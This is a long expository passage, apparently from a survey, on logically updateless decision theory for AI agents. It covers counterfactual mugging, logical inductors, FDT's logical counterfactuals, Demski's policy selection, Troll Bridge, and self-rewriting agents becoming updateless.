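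The post proves that a suitable prior exists and can be computed. To construct it, one draws sentences at random and keeps each sentence that is consistent with those already kept. The consistency check uses a logic of provability simple enough for a program to decide. A sentence's probability is the chance that it ends up among those kept. Ideally, an updateless agent would act like an updateful one in possible worlds that have almost no effect on the others. The post does not prove that an agent with this prior would do so, but it offers some hope by arguing that the two agents should choose nearly the same policy in such a world. It also does not show that the agent's beliefs become consistent as proofs accumulate, whereas one of the basic theorems about logical inductors establishes this for them.

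*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* describes Sam Eisenstat's prior as essentially a modification of an earlier prior of Demski's, which sampled sentences, and a rather fundamental advance. Demski had improved his own prior by sampling programs that print lists of sentences, so that certain infinite lists could have positive probability. The post looks for a counterpart to this change in Eisenstat's setting.

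It is easier to see what updatelessness means for a Bayesian than for a logical inductor. A Bayesian's later beliefs are its one prior conditioned on a list of observations, so an updateless version should leave out the conditioning. A logical inductor posts new prices without deriving them from a fixed prior in this way. However, a Bayesian can miss an easy pattern forever if none of its hypotheses is right about everything. A hypothesis that predicts every hard item in a sequence and treats the easy ones as coin tosses may never lose its weight.

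A logically updateless agent can still use what it learns, however one defines observations. Martín Soto notes in a discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that the agent declines to do so only where letting its actions depend on what it has learned looks harmful under its prior, for instance because other agents would exploit that dependence.

### Universal inductors know the digits already

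Garrabrant tried to use a universal inductor to avoid the problem of early beliefs. *Doubts about Updatelessness* describes this as roughly a logical inductor that is never given any theorems and whose prices must form a proper probability distribution at every stage. Conditioning it on the theorems of arithmetic makes it behave like a logical inductor for arithmetic.

The universal inductor looks like just what an updateless agent needs, because it can run long enough that its beliefs are no longer arbitrary, without being told which mathematical theory is true. One part of Garrabrant's agent produced logical facts. The other used the universal inductor, without access to those facts, to choose a policy for acting on whatever facts the first part produced.

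A short program can print the digits of pi forever, while a sequence that matches pi for a million digits and then departs from it usually needs a longer description, so a powerful universal inductor gives that sequence very little probability. After seeing the start of pi, the inductor predicts the rest correctly, even though it can't tell whether arithmetic is the theory it should believe. Garrabrant concluded that the inductor models uncertainty about which theory is true, whereas the mugging requires uncertainty about what a computation will output. His agent knows the digit before it chooses a policy, like the smart agent in Slepnev's problem.

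### Rewarding how an agent thinks

*Doubts about Updatelessness* describes an advantage of this failure: the agent can collect the prize without ever paying. In its version of the mugging, Omega asks the agent for $1 if a distant binary digit is 0, and pays it $2 if the digit is 1 and the agent would have paid had it been 0. Suppose the agent uses a universal inductor and already knows the digit. If the digit is 1, the agent adopts the policy of paying when asked, which earns $2 and costs almost nothing because Omega won't ask. If the digit is 0, it adopts the policy of refusing and keeps its dollar.

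This works only if Omega's simulation doesn't change what the agent knows about the digit. The simulation one would expect, in which the digit is 0 and the agent *computes* that it is 0, is not well defined. A universal inductor includes traders that calculate pi by familiar methods, by methods nobody has invented, by random sampling, and by encrypted programs whose purpose is impossible to recognize. Some of them check their own work and report an error if it is altered. To change the digit consistently, Omega would have to change everything connected with it, and eventually all of mathematics.

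Omega could instead change only the calculations of pi that it recognizes. The post then gives an example with two inductors, A and B, where the true digit is 1. Most of the wealth in A belongs to traders that calculate pi in disguised ways, which Omega misses. Inside the simulation, A still believes the digit is 1, so it follows its policy for that case and pays. Most of the wealth in B belongs to traders that Omega can alter, so B comes to believe the digit is 0 and refuses. Omega gives A the prize and B nothing, although the real A and B may believe the same things and act the same way. The post describes this as rewarding "the ritual of cognition" and considers the problem unfair.

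The objection is weaker if the digit is too distant for the agent to compute. The agent then has only Omega's word about whether the digit is even, and Omega can predict the agent by simulating its response to the words "the digit is even". The simulation doesn't require arithmetic to be different, so the problem is as fair as it was with a coin. The difficulty arises for agents powerful enough to compute the digit themselves. Unfortunately, those are the agents for which logical updatelessness was supposed to be useful, because an agent that can't compute the digit can only ignore Omega's announcement.

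The post also argues that an agent should want to know more before picking a policy, as long as the predictor holds that knowledge fixed. Suppose a first bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a second bit matches it 75% of the time. Omega plays the $2 game on the second bit, and the agent is allowed to look at the first.

- Always pay: ½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = $0.50
- Pay only if the first bit is 1: ½ × (¾ × $2 − ¼ × $1) = $0.625

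Looking helps because Omega imagines a different second bit but keeps the first. If Omega's imagined world changed the first bit too, the agent would do better to choose its policy without looking. The two versions of the game with demonstration flips differed in the same way.

More generally, the post recommends updating on everything that stays the same in the predictor's imagined world and choosing a policy for the rest. The proof assumes ordinary probabilities, so it doesn't quite cover logical inductors. Still, it suggests a less mysterious reading of logical updatelessness. The agent cares about a computation that the predictor is running in this world and tries to influence the result, so it need not care about worlds where pi is different.

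An agent could also be updateless about observations but updateful about computations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and it still pays when Omega uses a coin. It loses when Omega uses a digit it can compute, unless it committed to paying beforehand. How much that matters depends on how common such muggings are, and nobody has given a strong reason to expect many.

### The five-and-ten problem

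Besides not knowing the digits of pi, the agent also faces the problem of logical counterfactuals, which are statements about what would follow if a program gave an output that it does not give.

In the standard illustration, an agent that wants money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows its own source code and that of its surroundings, and searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get *x*, and if I take the $10 I get *y*". If it finds a proof in which *x* is larger than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Given enough time to search, the agent finds such a proof and takes the $5, although one would expect no such proof to exist.

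The agent takes the $5 because it can prove the statement P, "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because the agent did not take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent's axioms are strong enough to prove this. By Löb's theorem, axioms that prove "if P is provable, then P is true" also prove P itself. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

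The agent rejects the $10 because it has proved that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing. This is only vacuously true, because the agent never takes the $10. The proof is valid, so more thinking won't help.

Agents that use probabilities have a related problem. Computing the expected utility of an action, conditional on taking it, requires dividing by the probability of taking it. If an agent is certain that it will take the $5, the value of taking the $10 is 0/0, which is undefined. UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 avoid this only because the agent stays unsure of its own policy.

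### Functional decision theory and its missing graph

Functional decision theory (FDT) centers on logical counterfactuals. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a mathematical function. Levinstein and Soares explain in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that an FDT agent asks which output of that function would lead to the best outcome, instead of which physical act would. If a predictor evaluates the same function, its result must match the agent's for logical reasons, even though neither causes the other. This link is called subjunctive dependence. Levinstein and Soares present FDT as a generalization of Dai's theory.

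In the notation used so far, the rule is roughly:

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = the action *a* that maximizes E[*u* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*)]

*P* is the agent's probability distribution, *x* is what it has observed, and *G* is a graph of what depends on what. The "do" cuts links in the graph, as in CDT, but FDT sets the output of the algorithm rather than the agent's physical act. In Newcomb's problem, setting that output to "take one box" changes both the act and the prediction, so FDT takes one box and gets the $1 million.

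FDT's recommendations depend heavily on *G*, which has to show how the rest of the world would differ if a computation had a different result. This is easy when a predictor runs an exact copy of the agent's program. It is much less clear how *G* should treat a predictor that runs a similar program or reaches the same answer by another method. *Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges that a full specification of FDT needs both nontrivial logical counterfactuals and a notion of similarity.

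On the account of counterfactuals most familiar to philosophers, "if A were true, B would be true" holds when B is true in the closest possible worlds where A is true. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, and the counterfactual holds trivially for every B. So if taking the $10 is impossible, it is true both that taking it would lead to ruin and that taking it would lead to bliss. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* identifies the lack of a better account as one of FDT's main problems, alongside some very counterintuitive recommendations. Chris Leong's *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019) tried to provide a philosophical foundation and offered an informal scheme that still needed formalizing.

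Jessica Taylor, a coauthor of *Logical Induction*, thinks the search is misguided. In her earlier critique, *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, she imagines that you learn you are a robot with source code A. You believe you are free to do X or Y, and you do X. Later you run A on the same observations and find that it outputs X. Asking what would have happened if you had done Y then means asking about a world where A outputs something that A does not output.

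Taylor, writing as jessicata (2026), made a stronger claim on October 26 in *A cat-belling problem for FDT*. She considers suppositions that a program halts when it really runs forever, runs forever when it really halts, or returns something other than its actual output. If a program returns anything, any reasonable theory of arithmetic can prove what it returns. Adding the supposition that it returned something else makes the theory contradictory, so the theory then proves every statement. Taylor concludes that logical counterfactuals about computations do not exist. Because FDT needs them, she considers it ill-defined and impossible to formalize adequately.

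She separates this from a more modest claim, that constructing *G* is a philosophical problem as well as a difficult one. Yudkowsky and Soares had once described the difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical". The modest claim seems right, since they also admitted that they didn't know whether a satisfactory construction was possible. The stronger claim is less secure. Ordinary deduction breaks down under an impossible supposition, so logical counterfactuals can't be ordinary deductions. Some other principled rule might still work, though anyone who thinks so bears the burden of producing one.

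*How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (2026), a fable by transhumanist_atom_understander published a month later, suggests why people find such counterfactuals meaningful anyway. A customer sues a delivery robot for choosing an hour-long route when a 15-minute one existed, and proves this by simulating the pizza's flight at two launch velocities. The robot objects that a complete simulation would include its own program, which could never have chosen the shorter route. The judge accepts the customer's limited simulation. When robots try to plan with a complete simulation, they only see themselves starting another simulation, and so on until the memory runs out.

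This is a good answer for pizza delivery, because the launch is the only thing about the robot that affects the flight. But the limited simulation is essentially the causal model that CDT uses. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the box depend on the planner's program, so a model that omits the program also omits the reason to take one box. The fable ends with the question of whether one could simulate the whole station and still use the result to plan. FDT has yet to solve this problem.

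Taylor limits her argument to FDT's formula and explicitly exempts UDT. In the version of UDT given earlier, the agent only estimates what to expect *if* its policy turns out to pay, while it is still unsure whether the policy will. This is an ordinary conditional expectation, defined as long as the probability that the policy pays isn't zero. However, the agent must have sensible beliefs about options it will almost certainly reject.

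### Why correct counterfactuals wouldn't be enough

*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* points out that even if someone found the right theory of logical counterfactuals, an agent using it would still refuse to pay Omega. The agent knows that the digit is even, and no sensible theory would imply that the digit would be odd if the agent paid. Under a correct counterfactual, paying would just make the agent $100 poorer. An agent can thus solve the five-and-ten problem and still not be logically updateless.

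The post suggests replacing the prior with an average over many games. If the game is repeated on successive digits of pi, about half the digits are even, so always paying loses $100 in about half the games and wins $1,000 in the rest, for an average gain of $450 a game. Always refusing averages $0. The agent tracks the average that each of a finite set of strategies would have earned, and switches when another strategy is ahead by more than some small margin. If these averages converge and the effects of early mistakes fade over time, the agent's long-run average comes within that margin of the best strategy's. The guarantee fails if a single early decision has permanent effects.

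This agent can know every digit and still pay, because it doesn't judge paying by its effect on the present game alone. But someone has to decide which games belong to the series. If the series contains only games in which the digit is even, always paying loses $100 every time, so refusing is best. Omega's request and the facts about pi are the same in both series. The agent's decision therefore depends on the choice of series, as it earlier depended on the choice of prior, and mathematics doesn't determine either choice.

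## Choosing a policy early and computing its inputs later

An agent that needs a prior could take one from an early stage of its own thinking. Demski turned this idea into an algorithm in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (December 2017). The agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses its prices to choose a program. Then it runs the inductor for much longer, gives the program the new prices, and does what the program outputs. The later prices can affect what the agent does, but only in ways that looked good to it early on. Demski called the method "just a dirty trick", though one that solves more problems at once than any other trick he knew of.

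### The algorithm

Suppose the agent has time to run the inductor for *n* days. Let *f*(*n*) be a much smaller number of days, such as the logarithm of *n*, and call it *m* for short. The agent then computes:

policy = the program *p* that maximizes Eₘ[*u* | the agent's policy is *p*]

action = policy(Pₙ)

Eₘ is expected utility according to the prices on day *m*, and Pₙ is the full list of prices on day *n*. If *n* is 1,000,000 and *f* is the base-2 logarithm, rounded down, then *m* is 19. The agent chooses its program on day 19 and runs it on day 1,000,000.

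The first line is the rule of UDT 1.1 with the day-*m* prices in place of the prior. UDT 1.1 chooses among all possible tables of responses, but policy selection chooses from a limited set of programs. Most of the useful programs are short because they leave the difficult computation to the inductor. One takes whichever action has the highest expected utility according to Pₙ, so an agent that chooses it behaves updatefully. Another, meant for the prisoner's dilemma, looks up the price of "the other player will cooperate" and cooperates with probability slightly above that price.

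In Demski's full formula, the early inductor estimates each program's utility on an unspecified problem *x* for which *f*(*x*) is also *m*. It doesn't use problem number *n* itself because a statement that mentions *n* may be too long for it to have assigned a probability yet. If *f* is the base-2 logarithm rounded down, *f*(*x*) is 19 for every *x* from 524,288 to 1,048,575, so a program gets the same estimate whichever of about half a million problems the agent faces. The program can look at the real *n* later. Demski thought his method improved on averaging over many games because nobody has to place the decision in an arbitrary series. But the early inductor still evaluates each program on a group of problems, so the method doesn't completely remove the series.

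The set of programs has to grow with *n*, or it might never include the best program, but it also has to grow slowly. The agent picks the program with the highest estimated expected utility, so it tends to pick one it has overestimated. Suppose 1,000 programs are all worth $0, and the early estimates are spread between −$100 and $100. The agent will choose a program that appears to be worth nearly $100. A logical inductor should correct a persistent mistake like this, because a trader could profit by betting that the programs near the top are overrated. But if the set grows too fast, the trader can't find those programs in the time it has. Demski expected some rate of growth to work but did not calculate it.

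On some problems, which the early inductor can't predict, the agent explores by running a randomly chosen program instead of the best one. Exploration solves the five-and-ten problem because an agent that believed the $10 bill was worthless would still sometimes take it, and its inductor would learn that the belief was false.

### UDT2

Dai proposed a forerunner of this method, UDT2, on a private mailing list in January 2011 and later reposted it in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. Dai was worried about agents that think for too long. Suppose two UDT agents play a single prisoner's dilemma. Agent A has 10¹⁰⁰ steps to decide, and agent B has unimaginably more. While B works out the consequences of cooperating or defecting, it is likely to simulate A. Once B knows A's move, nothing B does seems to affect it, so B defects.

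Dai thought that A should turn itself into a program K, which simulates the original A and B and cooperates if and only if both turn themselves into K within some time limit. If B learns that A has done this, B can easily prove that A will defect unless B also becomes K in time, which gives B a reason to do so.

In UDT2, an agent chooses both which program to become and how long to think before becoming it. Dai suggested interrupting the agent's mathematical reasoning at intervals to evaluate which program would be best to become at that point. One option is a program that continues the reasoning and repeats the evaluation later.

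Dai was not very happy with UDT2 and left its exact formulation open. Paul Christiano asked how policy selection differed from UDT2. Demski answered that he could define policy selection precisely, and that *f* determines how updateless policy selection is. Demski knew of no problem that policy selection handles correctly and UDT2 would not.

### Which digits count as coins

In the mugging on the millionth digit of pi, the inductor prices each parity at about 50 cents if it can't work out the digit by day *f*(*n*). A program that pays is then worth $450, as with the coin, so the agent chooses one. By day *n* the inductor may have computed that the digit is even, but the program doesn't use the new price to decide whether to pay, so the agent still hands over the $100. If the inductor had computed this by day *f*(*n*), the agent would refuse.

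The choice of *f* determines which digits the agent treats as coin flips. Suppose *n* is a million and the inductor takes 500 days to work out the digit. The agent chooses on day 19 and pays if *f* is the base-2 logarithm, but it chooses on day 1,000 and refuses if *f* is the square root.

Slepnev raised a difficulty in the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski's February 2018 note. An agent too weak to compute the digit is also too weak to prove that the digit is hard to compute. In Slepnev's model, the agent searches short proofs, the predictor searches medium-length ones, and only a long proof shows how the coin landed. The agent pays, but only because it can't work out what would happen if it refused. It can't rule out that some medium-length proof shows the coin landed the other way, in which case the predictor would reward payers and refusers alike.

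Demski replied that an inductor doesn't need a proof that a digit is hard to compute. It can guess this from experience or from the assumptions cryptographers rely on, and if it can't, it is right to allow for the possibility that the digit is easy. Slepnev granted that this might work, and suggested that the agent could spend a small fixed time choosing a successor program and then run it. This is essentially policy selection. Demski answered with his own worry about policy selection, that the agent's early beliefs might be terrible.

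### When the agent can out-think the predictor

More computing power can also hurt an agent in Newcomb's problem. Gary Drescher, who contributed to Dai's mailing list, posed a version now known as Agent Simulates Predictor. The payoffs are the same as before, but the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. Before choosing, it can simulate the predictor and find out whether the second box holds the $1 million. The predictor can't simulate the agent but can reason about it.

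*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* works through a model by Slepnev in which both the agent and the predictor search for proofs. The agent first looks for a proof that some action brings $1,001,000, then for a proof that some action brings $1,000,000, and so on downwards, and takes the first action for which it finds one. It can prove what the predictor did by running the predictor's program. If the opaque box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes brings $1,001,000, and if it is empty, that taking both brings $1,000, so it takes both either way. The predictor has stronger axioms, so it can prove this in a few steps, and it leaves the opaque box empty.

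When the post swaps the two sets of axioms and limits the length of the agent's proofs, the agent proves that the box is full if and only if it takes only that box. It then takes only that box and gets $1 million. A commenter pointed out that in the losing case the agent can't prove from its axioms that the predictor's axioms are consistent, which arguably makes it right to take both boxes. The agent's proof that taking one box would earn it nothing is still worrying.

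Demski restates the problem for inductors. The agent can run its inductor for *n* days, but the predictor can run one for only *g*(*n*) days, where *g*(*n*) < *n*. The predictor fills the box if its price for "the agent takes one box" is at least 95 cents. An agent that waits until day *n* to decide knows what the predictor concluded, so it takes both boxes. The predictor learns to expect this and leaves the box empty.

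Policy selection solves this problem if *f*(*n*) is sufficiently smaller than *g*(*n*). On day *f*(*n*) the agent doesn't yet know what the predictor will conclude, but the predictor has time to repeat the agent's early calculation and see which program the agent chose. The contents of the box therefore depend on that choice. Taking one box is worth $1 million and taking both is worth $1,000.

The agent can do slightly better with a program that takes one box 96% of the time. This program stays above the predictor's threshold and collects the extra $1,000 the other 4% of the time, for an average of $1,000,040. If the predictor instead fills the box in proportion to its price, the agent should always take one box, because each percentage point of one-boxing then adds $10,000 to the box and costs only $10.

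The timing of *f* isn't always enough to solve a related problem. A creator wants an agent that plants flowers, and runs its code only after checking that it will predictably plant them. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. Once it knows that it exists, it sees nothing to gain by planting. Policy selection makes it plant if the early inductor can't yet tell whether the creator ran the code. But a designer might well include the agent's sense data among the inductor's axioms. The inductor could then infer from the start that the agent exists, and policy selection would no longer make the agent plant.

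### A letter about termites

EDT makes a different mistake in a problem known as XOR blackmail: it pays for good news. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares give, you have heard a rumor that your house has termites, which would cost you $1 million. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumor is true, and predicts what you would do on receiving a letter that asks for $1,000. It sends the letter if exactly one of these is true:

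- The house has no termites, and you will pay.
- The house has termites, and you will not pay.

You have just received the letter, which explains all of this. An EDT agent reasons that if it pays, there are no termites and it loses $1,000, whereas if it refuses, there are termites and it loses $1 million. So it pays, even if it knew in advance that it would.

However, paying does not affect whether the house has termites. If the chance of termites is 1%, a policy of refusing costs $10,000 on average, all of it in damage. A policy of paying costs $10,990, because the predictor also collects $1,000 in the 99% of cases without termites. The difference is much larger in an earlier version by Soares and Fallenstein, in which an AI that trades stocks faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal costing it $150 million, and the requested payment is $100 million. In that version, refusing costs $0.6 million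 on average and paying costs $100.2 million.

In Demski's version of the problem for policy selection, the predictor simulates an agent that has received the letter, whether or not the real agent will get one, and decides whether to send the real letter based on what the simulated agent does. On day *f*(*n*), the chance of termites is the same whichever program the agent chooses, so it chooses one that refuses.

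The agent has to choose a program before it learns of the letter, because policy selection judges programs by ordinary conditional expectations, much as EDT judges acts. If the letter were already among the early inductor's theorems, a program that refuses would again look like proof of termites.

Demski drew a lesson about logical counterfactuals from this. Someone looking at a decision problem from outside can put different agents into it and see how each one does. The agent inside can't do this, because the problem already contains that agent and no other. It can recover most of the outside view by going back to an early stage of its reasoning, when it doesn't yet know what it will do. Each stage gives a somewhat different picture of what depends on the agent's choice, and Demski saw no reason to call any of them the correct one. If he is right, there is no single correct graph for FDT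 to use.

### The troll and the bridge

Sam Eisenstat found a problem that seems to defeat policy selection whatever *f* is. *Troll Bridge* presents it as a story about an agent that wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow up the bridge with the agent on it if and only if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. What counts as dumb depends on the agent. For an agent that acts on proofs, a dumb reason might be that its axioms are inconsistent, which would let it prove anything. For an agent that explores, it might be a random choice to cross.

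Demski's version for policy selection uses exploration as the dumb reason. The agent gets 5 if it stays where it is, 0 if it crosses while exploring, and 10 if it crosses at any other time. It should obviously cross whenever it isn't exploring. But let C be the statement "if I cross, I get 0", and consider the following argument, which holds once *n* is large enough:

1. Suppose the early inductor has seen a proof of C.
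2. It then values crossing at 0, which is less than 5, so the best program does not cross.
3. If the agent crosses anyway, it must be exploring, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.
4. Therefore, if the early inductor has seen a proof of C, C is true.

The agent can follow this argument too. By Löb's theorem, axioms that prove the fourth step also prove C. The same theorem explains the agent's mistake in the five-and-ten problem, and Demski and colleagues describe it as a serious obstacle for agents that must prove their actions meet some criterion. Once the early inductor finds the proof of C, the agent crosses only when it explores. Each of those crossings ends in an explosion, so experience appears to confirm C.

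Choosing a slower-growing *f* only postpones this, because the early inductor will eventually see the proof as long as *f* keeps growing. According to *Troll Bridge*, a similar agent that decides directly from a logical inductor's prices might cross safely for a long time, apparently learning that the bridge is safe, and then find the proof and stop crossing.

In a version of the problem for agents that use probabilities, the agent refuses to cross even if it would lose only a millionth of a unit in the explosion and gain 10 from a safe crossing. It refuses because it is certain that crossing would lead to the explosion, not because it is weighing the risk cautiously.

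One reader thought this reasoning was sane, since an agent that would cross only if something had gone wrong with it should stay off the bridge. The reply was that nobody can evaluate a chess move that way, because a player has to work out where a move leads before calling it insane. Otherwise the player might avoid a good move only because they think they would have to be mad to make it, and think so only because they always avoid it.

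Dropping exploration would not help much, because without it or a similar rule the agent faces the five-and-ten problem again. A simple learning agent that explores but never reasons about proofs can cross the bridge if it starts out expecting the crossing to be safe.

The argument against policy selection is less certain than the basic Troll Bridge result. Demski only sketched the proof and had not checked it in detail, and it needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs found within a time limit. Christiano doubted that the proof worked and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the inductor's initial wealth wanted to cross. Demski answered that the trader would lose its money at once in an inductor whose prices jump to $1 as soon as a statement is proved. He accepted that the proof might fail for inductors whose prices move to $1 quickly but not immediately.

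### How early is early enough

Demski gives no rule for choosing *f*. An agent that chooses its program too early relies on almost arbitrary prices, and one that chooses too late already knows the digit of pi or the contents of the box. Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the start and decide at once how to respond, but an inductor that has barely started can't recognize a mugging. Waiting until its prices are sensible can also take far too long. If *f* is the base-2 logarithm, an agent that wants 1,000 days of thought before it chooses must be ready to run its inductor for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ days, a number with 302 digits.

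There may be no natural place to stop. Demski imagines a mugging that depends on whether a large number is prime, and asks how many quick tests for primality the agent should use when it judges the gamble. Suppose the number has 20 digits. Omega asks for $100 because it isn't prime, and would have given a predicted payer $1,000 if it were. About one 20-digit number in 45 is prime, and the chance rises as the agent rules out small factors:

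| What the agent knows when it chooses | Chance of a prime | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Only the number of digits | 2.21% | −$76 |
| Not a multiple of 2, 3 or 5 | 8.28% | −$9 |
| Not a multiple of 2, 3, 5 or 7 | 9.66% | $6 |
| The result of a complete test | 0% | −$100 |

An agent refuses if it stops after testing 5, pays if it stops after testing 7, and refuses if it finishes the test. Even a small change in *f* could reverse the decision, and more thinking doesn't move the agent steadily toward paying or refusing.

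Another participant in that discussion suggested looking at how Omega picked its mathematical statement. If Omega searched for complicated falsehoods, nobody should pay. If it was equally likely to pick a true statement, paying might be a good policy even when the statement is obviously absurd. This would make the choice of *f* less important, but the agent would need to know Omega's method and would again be deciding which games belong to the series.

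Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, proposed adding a layer, in which an inductor that had run for only *f*(*f*(*n*)) days would determine how to use the prices from day *f*(*n*), and those would then determine how to use the prices from day *n*. Soto replied that extra layers give more protection against harmful knowledge but leave the first decision to an inductor with even less sensible beliefs. An agent that has updated on too little has chaotic beliefs, and one that has updated on too much knows things it should have ignored. To avoid both problems in general, the agent would already have to know which facts to update on, and finding that out takes the kind of thinking it was trying to postpone.

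Soto's argument seems right, and it means a good *f* has to come from knowledge of the problems an agent is likely to meet. Demski would prefer to rely on human intuitions about what an agent should ignore. He thought an AI that ignores too much might give up control to beings we don't think exist, and one that ignores too little might miss opportunities to cooperate.

### Gains for you and gains for someone you might have been

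Some of these problems depend much less on the prior than others. *Two Types of Updatelessness* calls Agent Simulates Predictor an "all-upside" case, because choosing from the earlier standpoint makes you richer in the situation you are actually in. Counterfactual mugging is a "mixed-upside" case, because the gain goes to a possible self that you no longer believe in, and you can only use your prior to judge whether that gain is worth your $100.

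A reader objected that the gains go to a different possible self in both cases. If an agent takes one box, the predictor cannot have left that box empty, so the self that would have found it empty never exists. Demski agreed and restated the distinction in terms of the possible worlds that a policy rules out. Ruling out worlds is an improvement in all-upside cases however the probabilities shift, but it is a gamble in mixed-upside cases. Refusing to pay in XOR blackmail resembles the all-upside cases in this respect, since it saves money at any probability of termites below 100%.

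The distinction between all-upside cases and the rest is useful under logical uncertainty, where nobody can say which prior is the real one. Demski thought that one mechanism might handle the all-upside cases with strong guarantees, and that a messier one could handle the rest as well as possible. An earlier proposal, asymptotic decision theory, handled only the all-upside cases. Policy selection handles both kinds when *f* is suitable, but a bad choice of *f* can lead to poor results in both.

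Another reader thought studying theories that handle only the first kind was a waste of time, because they fail Dai's test and an AI would not keep them for long. Demski answered that full updatelessness might be impossible for an agent that is unsure about mathematics. Researchers might then have to give up reflective consistency and look for another way to get what they wanted from it.

### The agent is stuck with its first choice

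By 2019 Demski suspected that updateless decision theory was wrong in spirit as well as in detail. He still thought that agents should be updateless about observations, but thinking longer is also a kind of updating. For UDT2 to work well, an agent's early beliefs must at least reflect how poor they are, so that the agent knows to delay choosing a policy, and logical induction does not guarantee that they do.

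Other agents make this harder. An updateful agent can learn from experience how others tend to behave, but two updateless agents have to predict each other when they know least, and each may gain by choosing before the other does. Demski was also uneasy about treating logical uncertainty differently from other uncertainty, because he didn't expect a clean division between them. He raised the possibility of an agent that learns when to act updatelessly instead of being built that way.

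Policy selection doesn't settle whether an agent would keep its own decision theory, either. Demski considered a problem with several decisions in a row, where the agent chooses one program early and uses it for all of them, while its inductor runs longer before each decision. He thought the program would probably have no reason to replace itself with a similar, equally fast one, because it could look up what the inductor expects the other program to do and do the same.

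However, the agent would be consistent only because it is locked into a program it chose once, after very little thought. That program might be able to work out what other policies would do and copy the better ones, but the early inductor might not have chosen such a program. Demski wanted an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use and still be reflectively consistent, and he thought policy selection was unlikely to provide one.

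## The argument that a growing, self-rewriting agent becomes updateless

Policy selection needs a designer to divide the agent into an early stage that chooses a program and a later stage that runs it. In 2016, a year before Demski published the method, Garrabrant argued that the same division can arise without a designer. An agent that gains computing power over time and can rewrite its own code is always choosing what a more capable version of itself will run. He concluded that wherever you have such an agent, "you get an updateless agent". If this were always true, nobody would need to solve logical updatelessness in advance, because a growing agent would solve it for itself.

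### Writing a program for a stronger self

One can set out the argument in four steps:

1. A logically updateless agent chooses its policy using a limited amount of computation. It still learns the results of harder computations, but it doesn't use them to choose the policy.
2. A policy that assigns an action to every possible result of those harder computations is equivalent to a single program.
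3. An agent with little computing power that can rewrite itself chooses the program it will run when it has more.
4. The later agent therefore follows a plan that the earlier one made before doing the hard computations, so it is logically updateless.

The equivalence in step 2 works in both directions. You can turn a table of results and actions into a program that does the computations, finds the right row and returns the action. You can also turn a program into a policy by treating its output as the result of a hard computation and taking whatever action it specifies. The program is usually far shorter than the table. A table covering every possibility for the first thousand binary digits of pi has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows, while a program that computes the digits and pays if most of them are 1s takes a few lines.

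An agent using decision theory X would rewrite itself into an agent that researchers call "son of X". Garrabrant claims that son of X is the same as the logically updateless version of X, at least where agents gain computing power over time.

In this sense an agent is updateless only from the moment of the rewrite. If it rewrites itself at noon, it is updateless about what it computes in the afternoon, but it has already updated on whatever it computed in the morning. The four steps don't imply that the later agent will pay Omega. One of the programs available at noon is "always do what looks best at the time", and an agent that chooses it satisfies all four steps but still behaves updatefully. Which program the agent writes depends on how X compares programs. Garrabrant called this comparison a free parameter, and noted that standard UDT has the same gap, which people often fill with EDT.

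### One rewrite and four muggings

Suppose a CDT agent rewrites itself at noon. In the morning it computed a digit of pi and found it even. In the afternoon its successor will compute a more distant digit, which is also even. Omega then plays its usual game on one of these digits and asks for the $100 because the digit is even. Omega makes its prediction either by reading the new code after noon or by studying a copy of the old code and working out how the agent will rewrite itself.

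Garrabrant's argument works if Omega uses the distant digit and reads the new code, because the program that the agent writes at noon then causes Omega's prediction. Each parity still has a probability of ½, so a program that pays is worth $450 and one that refuses is worth nothing. The agent therefore writes a program that pays. That evening its successor pays $100, although it has computed the digit and knows there was never a prize to win.

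If Omega instead uses the digit from the morning, a program that pays is certain to lose $100, so the agent writes one that does not pay.

Now suppose Omega uses the distant digit but predicts from the old code. Let *r* be the probability that Omega predicted payment. Nothing the agent writes at noon can cause *r* to change, so by CDT's reckoning its options are worth:

- A program that pays: ½ × *r* × $1,000 − ½ × $100
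- A program that refuses: ½ × *r* × $1,000

Refusing is better than paying by $50 whatever *r* is, so the successor refuses. A good predictor will have foreseen this, so *r* is close to zero, and the agent gets about $0 from a game in which an agent that predictably pays expects $450.

An EDT agent treats its choice of program as evidence of what Omega predicted. If Omega is always right, writing a program that pays means that Omega predicted payment, so that program is worth $450 and the agent writes it, even though Omega made the prediction earlier. The agent still refuses to pay on the digit from the morning, because it has already found that digit to be even, and writing a program is no evidence that the digit is odd.

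| Digit computed | Omega predicts from | Son of CDT | Son of EDT | Updateless from before both computations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After noon | New code | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| After noon | Old code | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| Before noon | New code | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| Before noon | Old code | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

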